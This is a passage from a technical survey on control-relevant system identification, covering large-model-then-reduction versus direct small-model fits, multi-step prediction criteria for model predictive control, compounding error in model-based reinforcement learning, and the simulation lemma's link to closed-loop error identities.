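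Researchers still design experiments for accuracy over a whole region. Arbelaiz, Arora and Pillow (2026), in *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems*, choose the inputs that most reduce uncertainty about the dynamics over a region of states and inputs fixed in advance, with a weight on each part of it. In the example with the bumps, choosing a region around (5, 0) would steer the experiment much as ALCOI does, but the engineer would have to know beforehand that this region matters, whereas ALCOI infers it from the control cost and its first model.

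### Learning while the controller is in use

Exploration does not count against ALCOI's performance, but an adaptive controller controls worse while it explores, and its regret over T steps includes that loss. Finding the best balance between exploration and control is the dual control problem, which Wang, Colin and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration*, still describe as computationally intractable in most cases.

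The growth rates from the section on closed-loop data, log T for minimum variance control and √T for most linear quadratic problems, apply to very long horizons. Colin, Hjalmarsson and Bombois (2022) showed in *Optimal exploration strategies for finite horizon regret minimization* that when the horizon is fixed in advance, the engineer can do better with no test signal or with what they call immediate exploration. Wang reports in a poster that, for a static problem with one unknown parameter, the best strategy is either not to explore or to explore only at the first instant.

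A one-parameter version of tr(WP) explains this pattern. Suppose each step costs an extra a/I, where I is the information collected so far. The engineer starts with information I₀ and can buy an amount x in the first step at a price κ per unit. The total regret is then about

κx + aT/(I₀ + x),

which is lowest at x = √(aT/κ) − I₀, or at x = 0 if this is negative. With a = κ = 1 and I₀ = 10, exploration does not pay for horizons up to 100 steps. For 400 steps, the best x is 10, which reduces the regret from 40 to 30. Buying the same information later would cost as much and help for fewer steps.

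For long horizons, the regret grows like 2√(aκT), the √T rate. If normal operation adds information at a steady rate, as under minimum variance control, the loss at step t falls like 1/t without any exploration, so the regret grows like log T.

In practice, the constants a and κ matter as much as the rate, since halving their product cuts the long-run regret by about 30 per cent. In the 2023 preprint *Finite-Time Regret Minimization for Linear Quadratic Adaptive Controllers*, Colin, Hjalmarsson and Bombois observe that most earlier exploration strategies ignored the constant and used only white noise. They use experiment design instead. White noise uses part of its power on parameters that have little weight in W, and on frequencies where a given amount of information disturbs the plant more than necessary.

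## Large model then reduction, or a small model fitted directly

Some parameters have so little weight in W that errors in them hardly affect the controller. An engineer who wants a simple controller can leave these parameters out and fit a restricted-complexity model directly, using the input signal or a prefilter to supply the control-relevant weight. Most schemes of the 1990s worked this way. Engineers can instead fit a model large enough to represent the plant, then simplify that model, or the controller designed from it, under the same weight. Hjalmarsson's 2005 survey recommended starting with the large model, mainly for statistical reasons.

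### The large estimate as a summary of the data

A finite impulse response (FIR) model predicts the output as a weighted sum of the last n inputs. Let θ̂ be the weights that least squares returns. For any other weights θ, the sum of squared prediction errors is exactly

(sum at θ̂) + (θ − θ̂)ᵀR(θ − θ̂),

where R contains sums of products of past inputs. The covariance of θ̂ is the noise variance times R⁻¹. A smaller model corresponds to a particular choice of θ, for example one with most weights set to zero, so its fit depends on the data only through θ̂ and R. An engineer who kept these two and deleted the record could still fit every smaller model that the large one contains. For other model structures the formula is an approximation, which improves as the record gets longer.

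Wahlberg (1986) built an identification method on this idea. He fitted a large model by least squares, then reduced it to a small one by minimising a frequency-weighted squared difference between the two. He described this reduction as optimal in a minimum-variance sense. The natural weight is Φu/Φv, which is high where the large model is accurate. His 1989 paper developed the method as the "asymptotic ML approach" (ML for maximum likelihood).

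When a small model cannot represent the plant, the best small model depends on its purpose. For a given control objective, the best small model is a function of the plant, and the maximum likelihood estimate of any function of the parameters is that function evaluated at their maximum likelihood estimate. The engineer can therefore fit the large model without regard to control and apply the control weight afterwards, when reducing the model. Hjalmarsson (2009), in *System Identification of Complex and Structured Systems*, calls this invariance principle a separation principle.

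### What a direct fit loses

Suppose the plant is y(t) = u(t−1) + 0.5u(t−2) + e(t), where the input is white with variance 1 and e has variance 0.1. The small model is y(t) = b·u(t−1). With N samples, fitting b directly gives an estimate with a variance of about 0.35/N, while fitting both coefficients and keeping the first gives 0.10/N. Both estimates converge to b = 1, but the direct fit needs 3.5 times as much data for the same accuracy. This is because successive inputs are slightly correlated by chance in a finite record, so the neglected u(t−2) term adds noise to the direct estimate of b.

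The advantage comes from knowing that the input is white. If the engineer weights the reduction with the spectrum of the recorded input instead of its true spectrum, the two estimates are identical.

*L2 model reduction and variance reduction* (2002) reports that, for FIR models, reducing a larger model is always better than fitting the small one directly. Tjärnström extended the result to output-error models in *Variance Aspects of L2-Model Reduction When Undermodeling*. He proved that reduction never gives a larger variance than the direct fit if the noise is white and independent of the input, the large model contains the plant, and the data record is long. The difference in variance grows with the square of the bias error.

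He tested this on a simulated fourth-order plant with white input and noise, both of variance 1. He did 250 runs of 250 samples each. The table gives the largest eigenvalue of the parameter covariance matrix, which is the variance in the least certain direction.

| Order of the small model | Direct fit | Fit of full order, then reduction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.643 | 0.971 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.866 | 1.696 | 1.1 |
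| 3 | 241.0 | 176.8 | 1.4 |

The first-order model has by far the largest bias, and it gains the most. The third-order model fits the theory less well, because it has little bias but gains more than the second-order model. Its huge variances suggest that 250 samples barely determine its parameters, so large-sample theory may be unreliable here. Tjärnström also gave the large model the plant's true structure, which an engineer would not know, and he measured parameter accuracy, not controller performance.

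### Reduction under a control weight

When a small model is fitted directly, the prefilter must both match the noise and place the bias where it least harms control. Hjalmarsson points out that prefiltering amounts to changing the noise model, so a filter chosen for control conflicts with the assumptions behind the variance results. Fitting a large model first lets the engineer use the correct noise model in the fit and apply the control weight in the reduction.

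Daniel Rivera and Manfred Morari studied control-relevant model reduction in 1987. In the notation used here, the engineer looks for the small model G that minimises

∫ |Ĝ − G|² · |C Ŝ SG|² Φr dω,

where Ĝ is the large model, and Ŝ and SG are the sensitivity functions that Ĝ and G give with controller C. This is the weight from the section on the fitting criterion, with the unknown S0 replaced by Ŝ, which the engineer can compute. C still depends on the small model, so the calculation is still circular, but each iteration now runs on a computer and needs no new experiment.

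The engineer can also avoid the error that made the alternating schemes settle in the wrong place. After identifying the two coefficients above for the plant in the fast design, the engineer can simulate the achieved cost for any b and choose the b with the lowest cost (0.465 at b = 1.43), without the repeated experiments that IFT needs.

The other option is to design the full controller from the large model and simplify that. Brian Anderson and Yi Liu reviewed methods for this in 1989. The argument for simplifying last is that an error in a reduced model passes through the whole design, while a reduced controller can be compared directly with the one it replaces. If Ch is the full controller and Cl the simple one, the difference between their closed loops on the large model is

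(Cl − Ch) · Ĝ · Sh · Sl,

where Sh and Sl are the two sensitivity functions. Every factor except those that contain Cl is known before the reduction begins. Cl also stabilises Ĝ if both controllers have the same unstable poles and |(Cl − Ch)ĜSh| stays below 1 at every frequency.

For the fast design, the full controller is

u(t) = 0.5u(t−1) + 0.5u(t−2) + r(t) − y(t),

which makes the output repeat the reference exactly one sample later, at zero cost. The simple controller is u(t) = u(t−1) + k(r(t) − y(t)), with k = 1/b. The stability condition allows any positive k below 1.33, while the loop actually stays stable up to k = 2. The best value, k = 0.70, is well inside both limits. This calculation also shows the engineer the price of simplicity, since the cost rises from 0 to 0.465. A direct fit of the one-coefficient model would not reveal that a slightly larger controller removes the cost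 entirely.

These calculations certify the controller only on Ĝ, so the engineer still has to check it against the uncertainty set around Ĝ, for example with the nu-gap.

### When a small model is enough

The usual objection to large models is their variance, roughly (n/N)·Φv/Φu at each frequency. By this formula, a model of order 1,000 needs 1,000 times as much input energy as a first-order one for the same accuracy. Hjalmarsson adds an exact constraint for output-error models with white noise in open loop: the variance of the frequency response, multiplied by N·Φu and averaged over frequency, equals the number of plant parameters times the noise variance. An input that makes the model more accurate in one band must therefore make it less accurate in another, which he calls a water-bed effect.

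This objection applies to the large model but not necessarily to its reduction. In the two-coefficient example, fitting twenty coefficients and keeping the first would still give a variance of 0.10/N. The better argument for small models is that a well-chosen experiment can hide the dynamics that do not matter. Märta Barenthin's 2008 thesis, *Complexity Issues, Validation and Input Design for Control in System Identification*, attributes the success of identification in industry to suitable inputs, even though accurate models of real plants tend to be very complex.

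Suppose the engineer needs only the static gain of a plant with n FIR coefficients. With a white input, the variance of the estimated gain is n times the noise variance divided by the input energy. A constant input of the same power makes this variance n times smaller. Under a constant input the plant behaves like a simple gain, so a one-parameter model estimates the static gain as well as the full model does.

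A second example in Hjalmarsson's lecture slides on the same subject is a simulated fifth-order plant with a zero at 3, outside the unit circle. The model, y(t) = θ₁u(t−1) + θ₂u(t−2), has only two coefficients, and its zero is at −θ₂/θ₁. With a white input, the fit converges to the plant's first two impulse response coefficients, 1 and −2.5, which puts the model's zero at 2.5.

Now let each input value be a third of the previous one plus white noise. The best guess of an older input u(t−k) from the two inputs in the model is then (1/3)^(k−2)·u(t−2). The fit adds the effects of all older inputs to θ₂ with these weights, so θ₂ converges to −3 and the estimated zero to exactly 3. The result holds for a stable plant of any order. The input depends on the unknown zero, so the engineer must adapt it as the estimate improves. Hjalmarsson reports a proof by Cristian Rojas and László Gerencsér that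 the adaptive version converges to the plant's largest zero outside the unit circle.

An experiment cannot always hide the irrelevant dynamics. In the two-coefficient example, the best input for estimating the first impulse response coefficient is white noise, which excites all the dynamics. The slides therefore advise against fitting a model of too low an order and recommend model reduction instead.

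### The cost of complexity

Hjalmarsson's "cost of complexity" is the least experimental effort needed to obtain, with a chosen probability, a model good enough for its application. Effort is measured as input energy, the number of samples times the input variance. The cost of complexity depends on the noise, the required accuracy, the model order and the application's performance requirements.

He works it out for model reference control. A number ξ between 0 and 1 sets the bandwidth of the desired closed loop, and the mean-square relative error in the achieved sensitivity function must stay below 1/γ. For a plant with constant gain |G0| and white noise of variance λ, the cost is roughly

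γ · λ · ξn / |G0|².

The factor ξn acts as the number of parameters the data must determine. With n = 20 and ξ = 0.2, about four eigenvalues dominate the matrix of second derivatives of the control cost. The fast design corresponds to ξ = 1 and the slow one to ξ = 0.11, so on such a plant the slow design would need about a ninth as much energy. If the application depends on a fixed number of parameter combinations, as with the static gain, the energy needed does not grow with n.

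A low bandwidth does not reduce the energy that white noise needs. At ξ = 0.1, white noise needs ten times the minimum energy according to the approximation, and five times according to exact calculations for a model of order 10.

The uncertainty set should also cover only the quantities that matter. If an engineer uses a 95 per cent ellipsoid in all 20 parameters to guarantee the accuracy of one coefficient, the required input energy is proportional to 31.4. With a 95 per cent interval for that coefficient alone, it is proportional to 3.84, about an eighth as much.

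A matched experiment also makes it easier to choose the model order. Akaike's information criterion (AIC), a common tool for this, estimates how well each candidate would predict new data and penalises extra parameters. AIC's estimates also apply to control performance if the experiment makes the fitting criterion proportional to the control cost. In the model reference example, the models that AIC selected met the performance requirement in 93 per cent of runs with the optimal input and in 60 per cent with white noise.

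Hjalmarsson still estimates the full model first when the cost of complexity is low. If a few directions in parameter space dominate the control cost, he designs the experiment for those directions, estimates all the parameters, and then projects the estimate onto the important directions. Leaving parameters out of the fit could increase the variance, as in the two-coefficient example. However, if the experiment gives no information about the unimportant directions, as with the constant input, a model with only as many parameters as the data can determine is sufficient.

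### Choosing between them in practice

The large model is worth the effort if the engineer expects to change the objective. Raising the bandwidth requires another reduction but not necessarily another experiment, whereas a directly fitted model suits one controller, much as a task-specific world model suits one task. However, if the experiment was designed to hide some dynamics, its data cannot be used to design a controller that depends on them.

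Error bounds are another reason to fit a large model first. Comparing it with the small model gives an estimate of the small model's bias, which that model's covariance does not include.

Small models suit short data records. A plant with a time constant of 1 second, sampled every hundredth of a second, needs about 460 FIR coefficients to follow its impulse response down to 1 per cent of its peak, and a few hundred samples cannot determine that many. A model with poles as well as zeros needs far fewer parameters, but fitting it usually requires the kind of iterative search that failed in Ljung's simulations. One remedy is to apply the Steiglitz–McBride method to a high-order ARX estimate, which replaces the search with a series of least-squares problems. Everitt, Galrinho and Hjalmarsson published an asymptotically efficient version for open-loop data in 2018.

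Limited excitation has the same effect as a short record. An input made of k sine waves determines at most 2k parameters of a plant model that shares no parameters with the noise model. If the operators allow only one or two sine waves near crossover, the engineer has to fit a small model directly, and it will be accurate only near those frequencies.

### Regularised and control-oriented estimates

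Regularisation makes large models usable with shorter records by adding a penalty to the fitting criterion that favours smooth, decaying impulse responses. Suppose the true coefficients are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, the model has 50 of them, and least squares gives each a standard error of 0.1. The expected total squared error is 0.50. Shrinking each coefficient by the ideal factor reduces it to about 0.11, as if the model had 11 parameters. The ideal factors depend on the unknown plant, so the usual method estimates the strength and shape of the penalty from the data. Ju, Wahlberg and Hjalmarsson (2025) report comparable performance from estimators that skip this tuning step. But a penalised estimate is biased, and reducing it carries that bias into the small model.

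The penalty can also encode properties that matter for control. Sivaranjani and colleagues distinguish soft constraints, which add a penalty to the fit, from hard constraints on the optimisation and from model structures that have the desired property by construction. Their main examples are dissipativity (the system cannot release more energy than it has stored or received), monotonicity and physical symmetries. Standard design methods can turn some of these properties into stability guarantees. Enforcing a property that the plant has reduces variance without adding bias, but if the plant lacks it, the model is wrong about the property that the guarantee relies on.

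This kind of regularisation preserves a property that many controllers can use, whereas the control weight in the reduction integral places the remaining error where a particular controller tolerates it. Sivaranjani and colleagues cite experiments in which physics-informed neural networks matched or outperformed unstructured ones when training data were limited. Those experiments compared prediction accuracy, which is weak evidence of how well a controller designed from either kind of model would perform.

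## Multi-step prediction criteria for model predictive control

The control weights in the earlier sections depend on a controller that the engineer does not yet have. MPC makes this problem easier because the engineer knows in advance that the controller will use the model to plan over the next P samples, and can fit the model to predict well over that horizon.

### From the control cost to the fitting criterion

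In the simplest version of MPC, the controller chooses the inputs that minimise

Σ [r − ŷ(t+j|t)]², summed over j = 1, …, P,

where ŷ(t+j|t) is the output predicted at time t for j samples later. The real output differs from this prediction by the j-step error εj. If the planned inputs run to the end of the horizon, the triangle inequality gives

√(actual cost) ≤ √(predicted cost) + √(Σ εj²).

The sum of squared errors over the horizon therefore limits how much worse the result can be than the plan. The one-step error is only the first of the P terms in that sum.

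In the early 1990s, David Shook, Coorous Mohtadi and Sirish Shah turned this sum into a fitting criterion for generalised predictive control (GPC), an adaptive form of MPC. The adaptive controllers of the time fitted their models one step ahead and then used them to predict many steps ahead. Shook, Mohtadi and Shah (1991), in *Identification for long-range predictive control*, showed that this frequently led to unstable loops unless the engineer first passed the data through a band-pass filter. They proposed choosing the model parameters θ to minimise the same kind of sum as the controller does,

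V(θ) = 1/((N − P)P) · Σt Σj εj(t, θ)².

A year later, Shook, Mohtadi and Shah (1992), in *A control-relevant identification strategy for GPC*, showed that under certain conditions the best model for predictive control minimises a criterion that is the dual of the control cost, in that the fit adjusts the model with the inputs fixed, whereas the controller adjusts the inputs with the model fixed.

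This criterion still differs from closed-loop performance in two ways. MPC applies only the first planned input and then plans again, so errors in later predictions affect the plant only through that input. The recorded inputs also differ from the ones the controller will choose. In *Bias Distribution in MPC Relevant Identification* (2002), Gopaluni, Patwardhan and Shah acknowledged that nobody had clearly proved that models identified with multi-step criteria perform better in closed loop.

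### The multi-step fit as a filtered one-step fit

Suppose the model is y = Gu + He, where e is white noise and H = 1 + h₁z⁻¹ + h₂z⁻² + …. The disturbance j samples ahead is

e(t+j) + h₁e(t+j−1) + … + hⱼ₋₁e(t+1) + (terms in e(t), e(t−1) and earlier).

The data up to time t determine the terms in brackets, so a good predictor includes them. Nobody can predict the other j terms. If the model is correct, the j-step error is therefore Fj·e, where Fj = 1 + h₁z⁻¹ + … + hⱼ₋₁z⁻⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ contains the first j terms of the noise model. The relation between the errors also holds when the model is wrong:

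εj = Fj·ε1.

If the engineer fixes H in advance, the multi-step criterion is a one-step criterion with a prefilter D that satisfies |D|² = Σ|Fj|². In the bias integral, the weight on the model error becomes Φu·Σ|Fj|²/|H|².

In one example, Gopaluni and colleagues use H = 1/(1 − 0.8z⁻¹), which describes slowly varying disturbances. Then Fj/H = 1 − 0.8ʲz⁻ʲ, and for a white input the weight at frequency ω, averaged over a horizon of P steps, is proportional to (1/P) Σⱼ₌₁ᴾ |1 − 0.8ʲe^(−iωj)|².

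| Horizon P | Weight at zero frequency | Weight at the highest frequency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 81 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 1.55 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 1.2 |

The one-step fit gives very little weight to the plant's slow behaviour, and a longer prediction horizon P restores the balance. As P grows, the weight approaches that of an output-error fit, which fixes the noise model H at 1. Gopaluni and colleagues argue against using an output-error fit from the start because the multi-step criterion balances low and high frequencies for the horizon that the controller actually uses. With a horizon of five samples, fast dynamics still matter more than slow ones.

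The filter is low-pass for disturbances that vary slowly, which is the usual case in industry. If the noise is strongest at high frequencies, the filter emphasises those instead. If the noise is white, every Fj equals 1 and the multi-step criterion gives the same result as the one-step criterion.

Industrial MPC usually adds the latest gap between the measured and simulated outputs to every prediction. This is equivalent to assuming the noise model H = 1/(1 − z⁻¹), which gives Fj/H = 1 − z⁻ʲ. The weight on model error is then zero at zero frequency for every horizon, because the correction removes any constant error. At 0.05 rad per sample, the weight in a one-step fit is 1,600 times smaller than at the highest frequency, but with a horizon of 20 it is only six times smaller. The multi-step criterion therefore gives almost no weight to the slowest errors, and one-step accuracy no longer dominates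 it. This probably explains why band-pass filters worked in practice.

### A second-order plant and a first-order model

Suppose the plant is

y(t) = 0.3y(t−1) + 0.3y(t−2) + u(t−1)

with white input, no noise and unlimited data. Its static gain is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. The model is first-order, ŷ(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1), so it cannot represent the term in y(t−2).

One-step least squares sets a to the correlation between successive outputs, 0.3/0.7 = 0.429, and b to the plant's first impulse response coefficient, 1. The noise model of this ARX structure changes with a, so no fixed filter reproduces the multi-step fit exactly. Minimising V(θ) directly gives the following models.

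| Horizon P | Pole a | Input gain b | Static gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.429 | 1.000 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.491 | 0.958 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 0.547 | 0.933 | 2.06 |
| 20 | 0.582 | 0.913 | 2.18 |
| Whole simulated response | 0.593 | 0.904 | 2.22 |
| True plant | – | – | 2.50 |

Like the earlier ARX fit, the one-step fit is exact only for the first sample of the response to an input, and here it underestimates how long the effect lasts. Fits over longer horizons are somewhat less accurate at the first sample but closer to the total effect. Even the fit to the whole response has a static gain 11 per cent below the true value, because the model structure is too simple.

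Now suppose an engineer wants the output to settle at 1 and applies the constant input that the model predicts will achieve this. With the one-step model this input is 1/1.75 = 0.571, and the real output settles at 1.43. With the model fitted to the whole response, the real output settles at 1.12. If the output must stay below 1.2, it exceeds the limit only with the one-step model, at the sixth sample. Adding the limit to the optimisation would not prevent this, because the one-step model predicts an output of 1.

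That calculation uses no feedback. The table compares it with two controllers that apply the offset correction at every sample. One assumes a constant future input, and the other chooses its input to reach the target in a single sample.

| Highest real output for a target of 1 | One-step fit | Fit to the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| Constant input, computed once | 1.43 | 1.12 |
| Constant input, recomputed at every sample | 1.13 | 1.03 |
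| Target reached after one sample | 1.26 | 1.30 |

Feedback removes most of the difference between the two models. The one-step model is slightly better for the controller that plans one sample ahead, so the fitting horizon should match the control horizon.

### The noise model and separate predictors

If the noise model is fixed in advance, the engineer has to guess it. Pan and Lee, in *Modified Subspace Identification Method for Building a Long-Range Prediction Model*, warn that this guess can strongly influence both the identified model and the controller. Gopaluni and colleagues estimate the noise model instead. When G can represent the plant, they first fit it with H = 1, then choose the noise model that minimises the summed multi-step errors. The plant model is then the same for every horizon, and the noise model only determines how much the predictor adjusts after an error. In one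 example, the real disturbance has two poles at 0.8 but the noise model has only one, and the best position for that pole changes with P. Gopaluni, Patwardhan and Shah, in *MPC relevant identification*, develop this variant for finite impulse response models.

This tuning matters only if the controller uses the noise model, H. In their review *Recent Advances and Challenges in Process Identification*, Jørgensen and Lee report that industrial designs seldom do. They consider this risky because the plant model, G, is fitted together with H as a single predictor. If an engineer discards H, the remaining errors in G are ones that suited the combined predictor.

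The equivalence with prefiltering also fails for plants with several inputs and outputs, because Fj and H are then matrices and the order of multiplication matters. Pan and Lee put Fj into the noise model instead of prefiltering the data, and alternate between fitting the model and recomputing Fj. They start from a subspace method that they modify to minimise the error k steps ahead. Subspace methods estimate a state-space model with linear algebra instead of an iterative search.

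They tested the modified subspace method on a simulated chain of six mixing tanks with a recycle stream and a long delay. The controller has to infer the concentration in the last tank from measurements in the first. They generated 50 data sets of 4,000 samples and set k to 50.

| Error in predicting the last tank | Standard method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|
| k steps ahead, mean | 0.784 | 0.418 |
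| k steps ahead, best model | 0.159 | 0.146 |
| k steps ahead, worst model | 6.68 | 0.97 |
| One step ahead, mean | 0.626 | 0.419 |

The best models from the two methods are almost equally good, so most of the improvement comes from avoiding very bad ones. The modified method also predicts better one step ahead, although its criterion is not designed for this. If the methods differed only in where they place the bias, the modified method should have been less accurate one step ahead, so the standard method seems to have had numerical or statistical problems as well. The standard method produced 28 unstable models of a stable plant, against 23 for the modified method, and many of its unstable models led to very poor control.

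Engineers can also avoid iterating a model by fitting a separate predictor for each step of the horizon, as Rossiter and Kouvaritakis proposed in 2001. Each predictor is an ordinary least-squares fit with a single minimum. For the plant above and a white input, these predictors recover the true impulse response up to P samples, so with a horizon of 20 they predict the static gain almost exactly. But the predictor for step j has one coefficient for the current output and j for the inputs, so the 20 predictors need 230 coefficients instead of two. Gopaluni and colleagues point out that estimating so many takes a large data record.

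*Indirect data-driven predictive control and the state-space predictor* (2026) connects the two approaches by iterating one identified state-space model to build the predictors for all steps. It proves that predictive control with these predictors is equivalent to MPC with that model. The method keeps the state-space model's small number of parameters and does not need a separate state estimator.

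### What theory predicts for limited data

Until recently, the choice between these options rested mostly on simulations. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, compare three methods for linear plants:

- a one-step model fitted one step ahead and then iterated,
- the same one-step model fitted to the errors over the whole horizon,
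- a direct predictor with separate coefficients for each step.

If the full state is measured and the model has the right structure, the one-step fit, the one-step model trained with a multi-step loss, and the direct multi-step predictor all converge to the truth, and their excess prediction error falls as 1/N. The constant is smallest for the one-step fit and largest for the direct predictor. The one-step fit uses the fact that the same dynamics apply at every step, and each of its residuals contains only one sample of noise. A j-step residual accumulates j samples of noise, and successive residuals share some of those samples, so they contain less independent information.

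How much worse the direct predictor does than the iterated one-step model depends on the plant. Take x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t) with unit noise and predict five steps ahead. The excess error of the iterated model is 25a⁸/N. For a = 0.5 this is about 0.10/N, while the direct predictor has 2.2/N, about 23 times as much. For a = 0.95 the figures are 16.6/N and 18.9/N, so the choice hardly matters for a slow plant. In a fast-decaying plant, the current state has little effect five steps later, so the iterated model correctly predicts a value near zero, while the direct predictor fits noise. Somalwar and colleagues note that in plants with several modes the gap can persist as long as any one mode decays quickly.

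The order reverses when the model has the wrong structure. In their analysis, the sensor measures only part of the state, with noise, and all three methods predict from the latest measurement alone. With unlimited data, the direct predictor has the smallest remaining error and the iterated one-step fit has the largest. In one example, both poles of the plant are at 0.9, but the one-step fit converges to a pole at 0.99, so iterating it over a long horizon predicts effects that last far too long. In the second-order example above, the one-step fit had the opposite error, so the direction of the error depends on the plant and the noise.

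Somalwar and colleagues also used the predictors in a controller with a horizon of 20 and a quadratic cost. With the correct structure, the one-step fit gave a lower control cost than the one-step model trained with a multi-step loss, and they proved this up to a term that shrinks exponentially with the horizon. In their simulation, the direct predictor also gave a lower control cost than the one-step model trained with a multi-step loss, even though it predicted less accurately. Prediction error over the horizon is therefore still only a proxy for control performance.

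With partial measurements and both of the plant's poles at 0.75, only the direct predictor led to a stable loop. The other two controllers destabilised a plant that is stable without control. Somalwar and colleagues suggest that multi-step errors are dominated by the slowest modes, which matter most for stabilisation. They have no general theory for partial measurements, only numerical examples.

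The comparison omits a larger model, the remedy that follows from the previous section. All three predictors use only the latest measurement, and a model with several past outputs and inputs could represent this plant much better. The results therefore support multi-step fitting when the engineer cannot remove the structural error, and one-step fitting when they can.

### Multi-step losses for neural dynamics models

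The same trade-off arises in model-based reinforcement learning, where researchers call the growth of errors over an iterated prediction compounding error. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a typical bound for a learned latent model. Suppose the model's one-step error is at most ε everywhere the predictions go, and the true dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that two states a distance d apart lead to next states at most L·d apart. If both start from the same state and receive the same actions, the error after k steps is at most

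ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

For ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, this is 0.10 if L = 0.9, 0.50 if L = 1, and 11.6 if L = 1.1.

This is a worst case for actions fixed in advance. Feedback can make even an unbounded prediction error harmless, as in the opening section's integrator example, and a controller that replans at every step starts each prediction from a new measurement. But the bound assumes that ε holds in the states the planner chooses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the more an agent plans inside a flawed model, the more it may exploit the model's errors. An optimiser selects plans with good predicted results, and some of these look good only because the model is wrong. A small average error on the training data does not limit the error on such plans.

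The remedies closely match the classical ones. Researchers train a one-step network on the error of its iterated predictions, which is Shook's criterion with a neural network in place of a linear model. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, instead trained models that take a sequence of actions and directly output the result, like the separate predictors of Rossiter and Kouvaritakis. They reported better value estimates and actions than with a one-step model. As in the classical case, separate predictors need more parameters, and *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that learning H models to look H steps ahead is significantly harder than learning one.

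Training through iterated predictions is also numerically difficult. Even in a linear model with pole a, the j-step prediction contains aʲ, so the criterion is not convex in a. The derivative of aʲ is j·aʲ⁻¹, which for j = 50 is about 0.3 at a = 0.9 and about 5,300 at a = 1.1. A small update to a slightly unstable model can therefore change the loss greatly, while distant steps add almost nothing to the gradient of a stable model. In the linear experiments, Somalwar and colleagues start the multi-step fit from the one-step solution, much as Ljung started output-error fits from a filtered ARX model.

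More recent work often avoids iteration by predicting a whole segment of the trajectory at once with a diffusion model, a generative model that turns noise into a sample in small steps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a comparison on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for reinforcement learning. Diffusion world models had smaller compounding errors than one-step models, which became unreliable over longer simulated horizons. The book credits both the expressive power of diffusion models and the joint prediction of the sequence. The comparison changes both at once, so it cannot separate the benefit of the multi-step criterion from that of a richer model class. A richer class reduces what Somalwar and colleagues call structural error, and that error is the main reason to fit over several steps.

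*SkyJEPA* (2026) goes furthest towards real hardware. Its latent model is trained only on simulated data with randomised physical parameters and predicts a quadrotor's motion over long horizons. A sampling-based controller uses the model to fly the quadrotor outdoors. The flights show that a learned long-horizon model can work in a real predictive controller. They are weaker evidence about the fitting criterion, because the system also relies on a latent representation, a physics-inspired module that converts it into physical states, and the randomised training data. A direct test would keep the network, data and controller fixed and change only the number of steps in the loss. Somalwar and colleagues ran this kind of test for linear models, but for a nonlinear system with two states they compared only prediction errors. Over 200 data sets of 300 samples, the three methods ranked in the same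 order as in the linear theory, with both full and partial measurements. Somalwar and colleagues leave closed-loop tests in model-based reinforcement learning to future work.

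## Where the same results appear in decision-aware world models

Reinforcement learning uses different names for the objects in the earlier sections. The plant is an environment with a state s, and the controller is a policy π that picks an action in each state. Each step gives a reward, and the return is the sum of these rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s. The transition function P gives the probabilities of the next state in the real environment, and P̂ is the world model's version. The same policy therefore has a value V̂ in the model, corresponding to the designed loop, and a value V in reality, corresponding to the achieved loop.

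### One identity in two notations

Under a fixed policy, the value of a state is its reward r plus the discounted average value of the next state. If the reward is known, this gives V = r + γPV in the environment and V̂ = r + γP̂V̂ in the model. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

V − V̂ = γP(V − V̂) + γ(P − P̂)V̂.

Substituting this equation into itself again and again gives

V − V̂ = Σₜ γᵗPᵗ · γ(P − P̂)V̂.

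In reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma expresses the gap between a policy's return in the real environment and its return in the model as a discounted sum of differences, one for each state the policy visits in the real environment. Each difference is the average of V̂, the policy's value function in the model, over the true next states minus its average over the predicted ones. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states the lemma as an exact equality, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a version with a separate term for errors in the reward.

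The resemblance to the closed-loop error identity goes beyond appearance, because both follow from one line of algebra. For any invertible A and B,

A⁻¹ − B⁻¹ = A⁻¹(B − A)B⁻¹.

Setting A = 1 + G0C and B = 1 + ĜC gives the difference between the sensitivity functions of the two loops. Setting A = 1 − γP and B = 1 − γP̂, and applying both sides to r, gives the simulation lemma. Each factor in the first result therefore corresponds to a factor in the second.

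| Closed-loop identity | Simulation lemma | Can the designer compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| S0, the real loop's sensitivity | Discounted visits to each state in the real environment | No, only by running the policy |
| G0 − Ĝ | P − P̂ | No |
| C | The policy, which limits P − P̂ to the actions it takes | Yes |
| Ŝ, the designed loop's sensitivity | V̂, the model's own value function | Yes |

A scalar loop shows the match in numbers. Suppose the state is multiplied by α at every step in reality and by α̂ in the model, and the cost is the squared state. Starting from 1, the two total costs are 1/(1 − γα²) and 1/(1 − γα̂²), and their difference is

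γ(α² − α̂²) / [(1 − γα²)(1 − γα̂²)].

One factor in the denominator depends only on the real loop and the other only on the model's loop, as S0 and Ŝ do.

The order of the factors makes no difference in a loop with one input and one output, but it does in the simulation lemma. One form of the lemma uses the states visited in the real system and the model's value function, and the other uses the states visited in the model and the real value function. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a bound of the second type, which it credits to Kearns and Singh. The designer can compute the states visited in the model by simulation, but does not know the real value function.

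### What a discounted return leaves out

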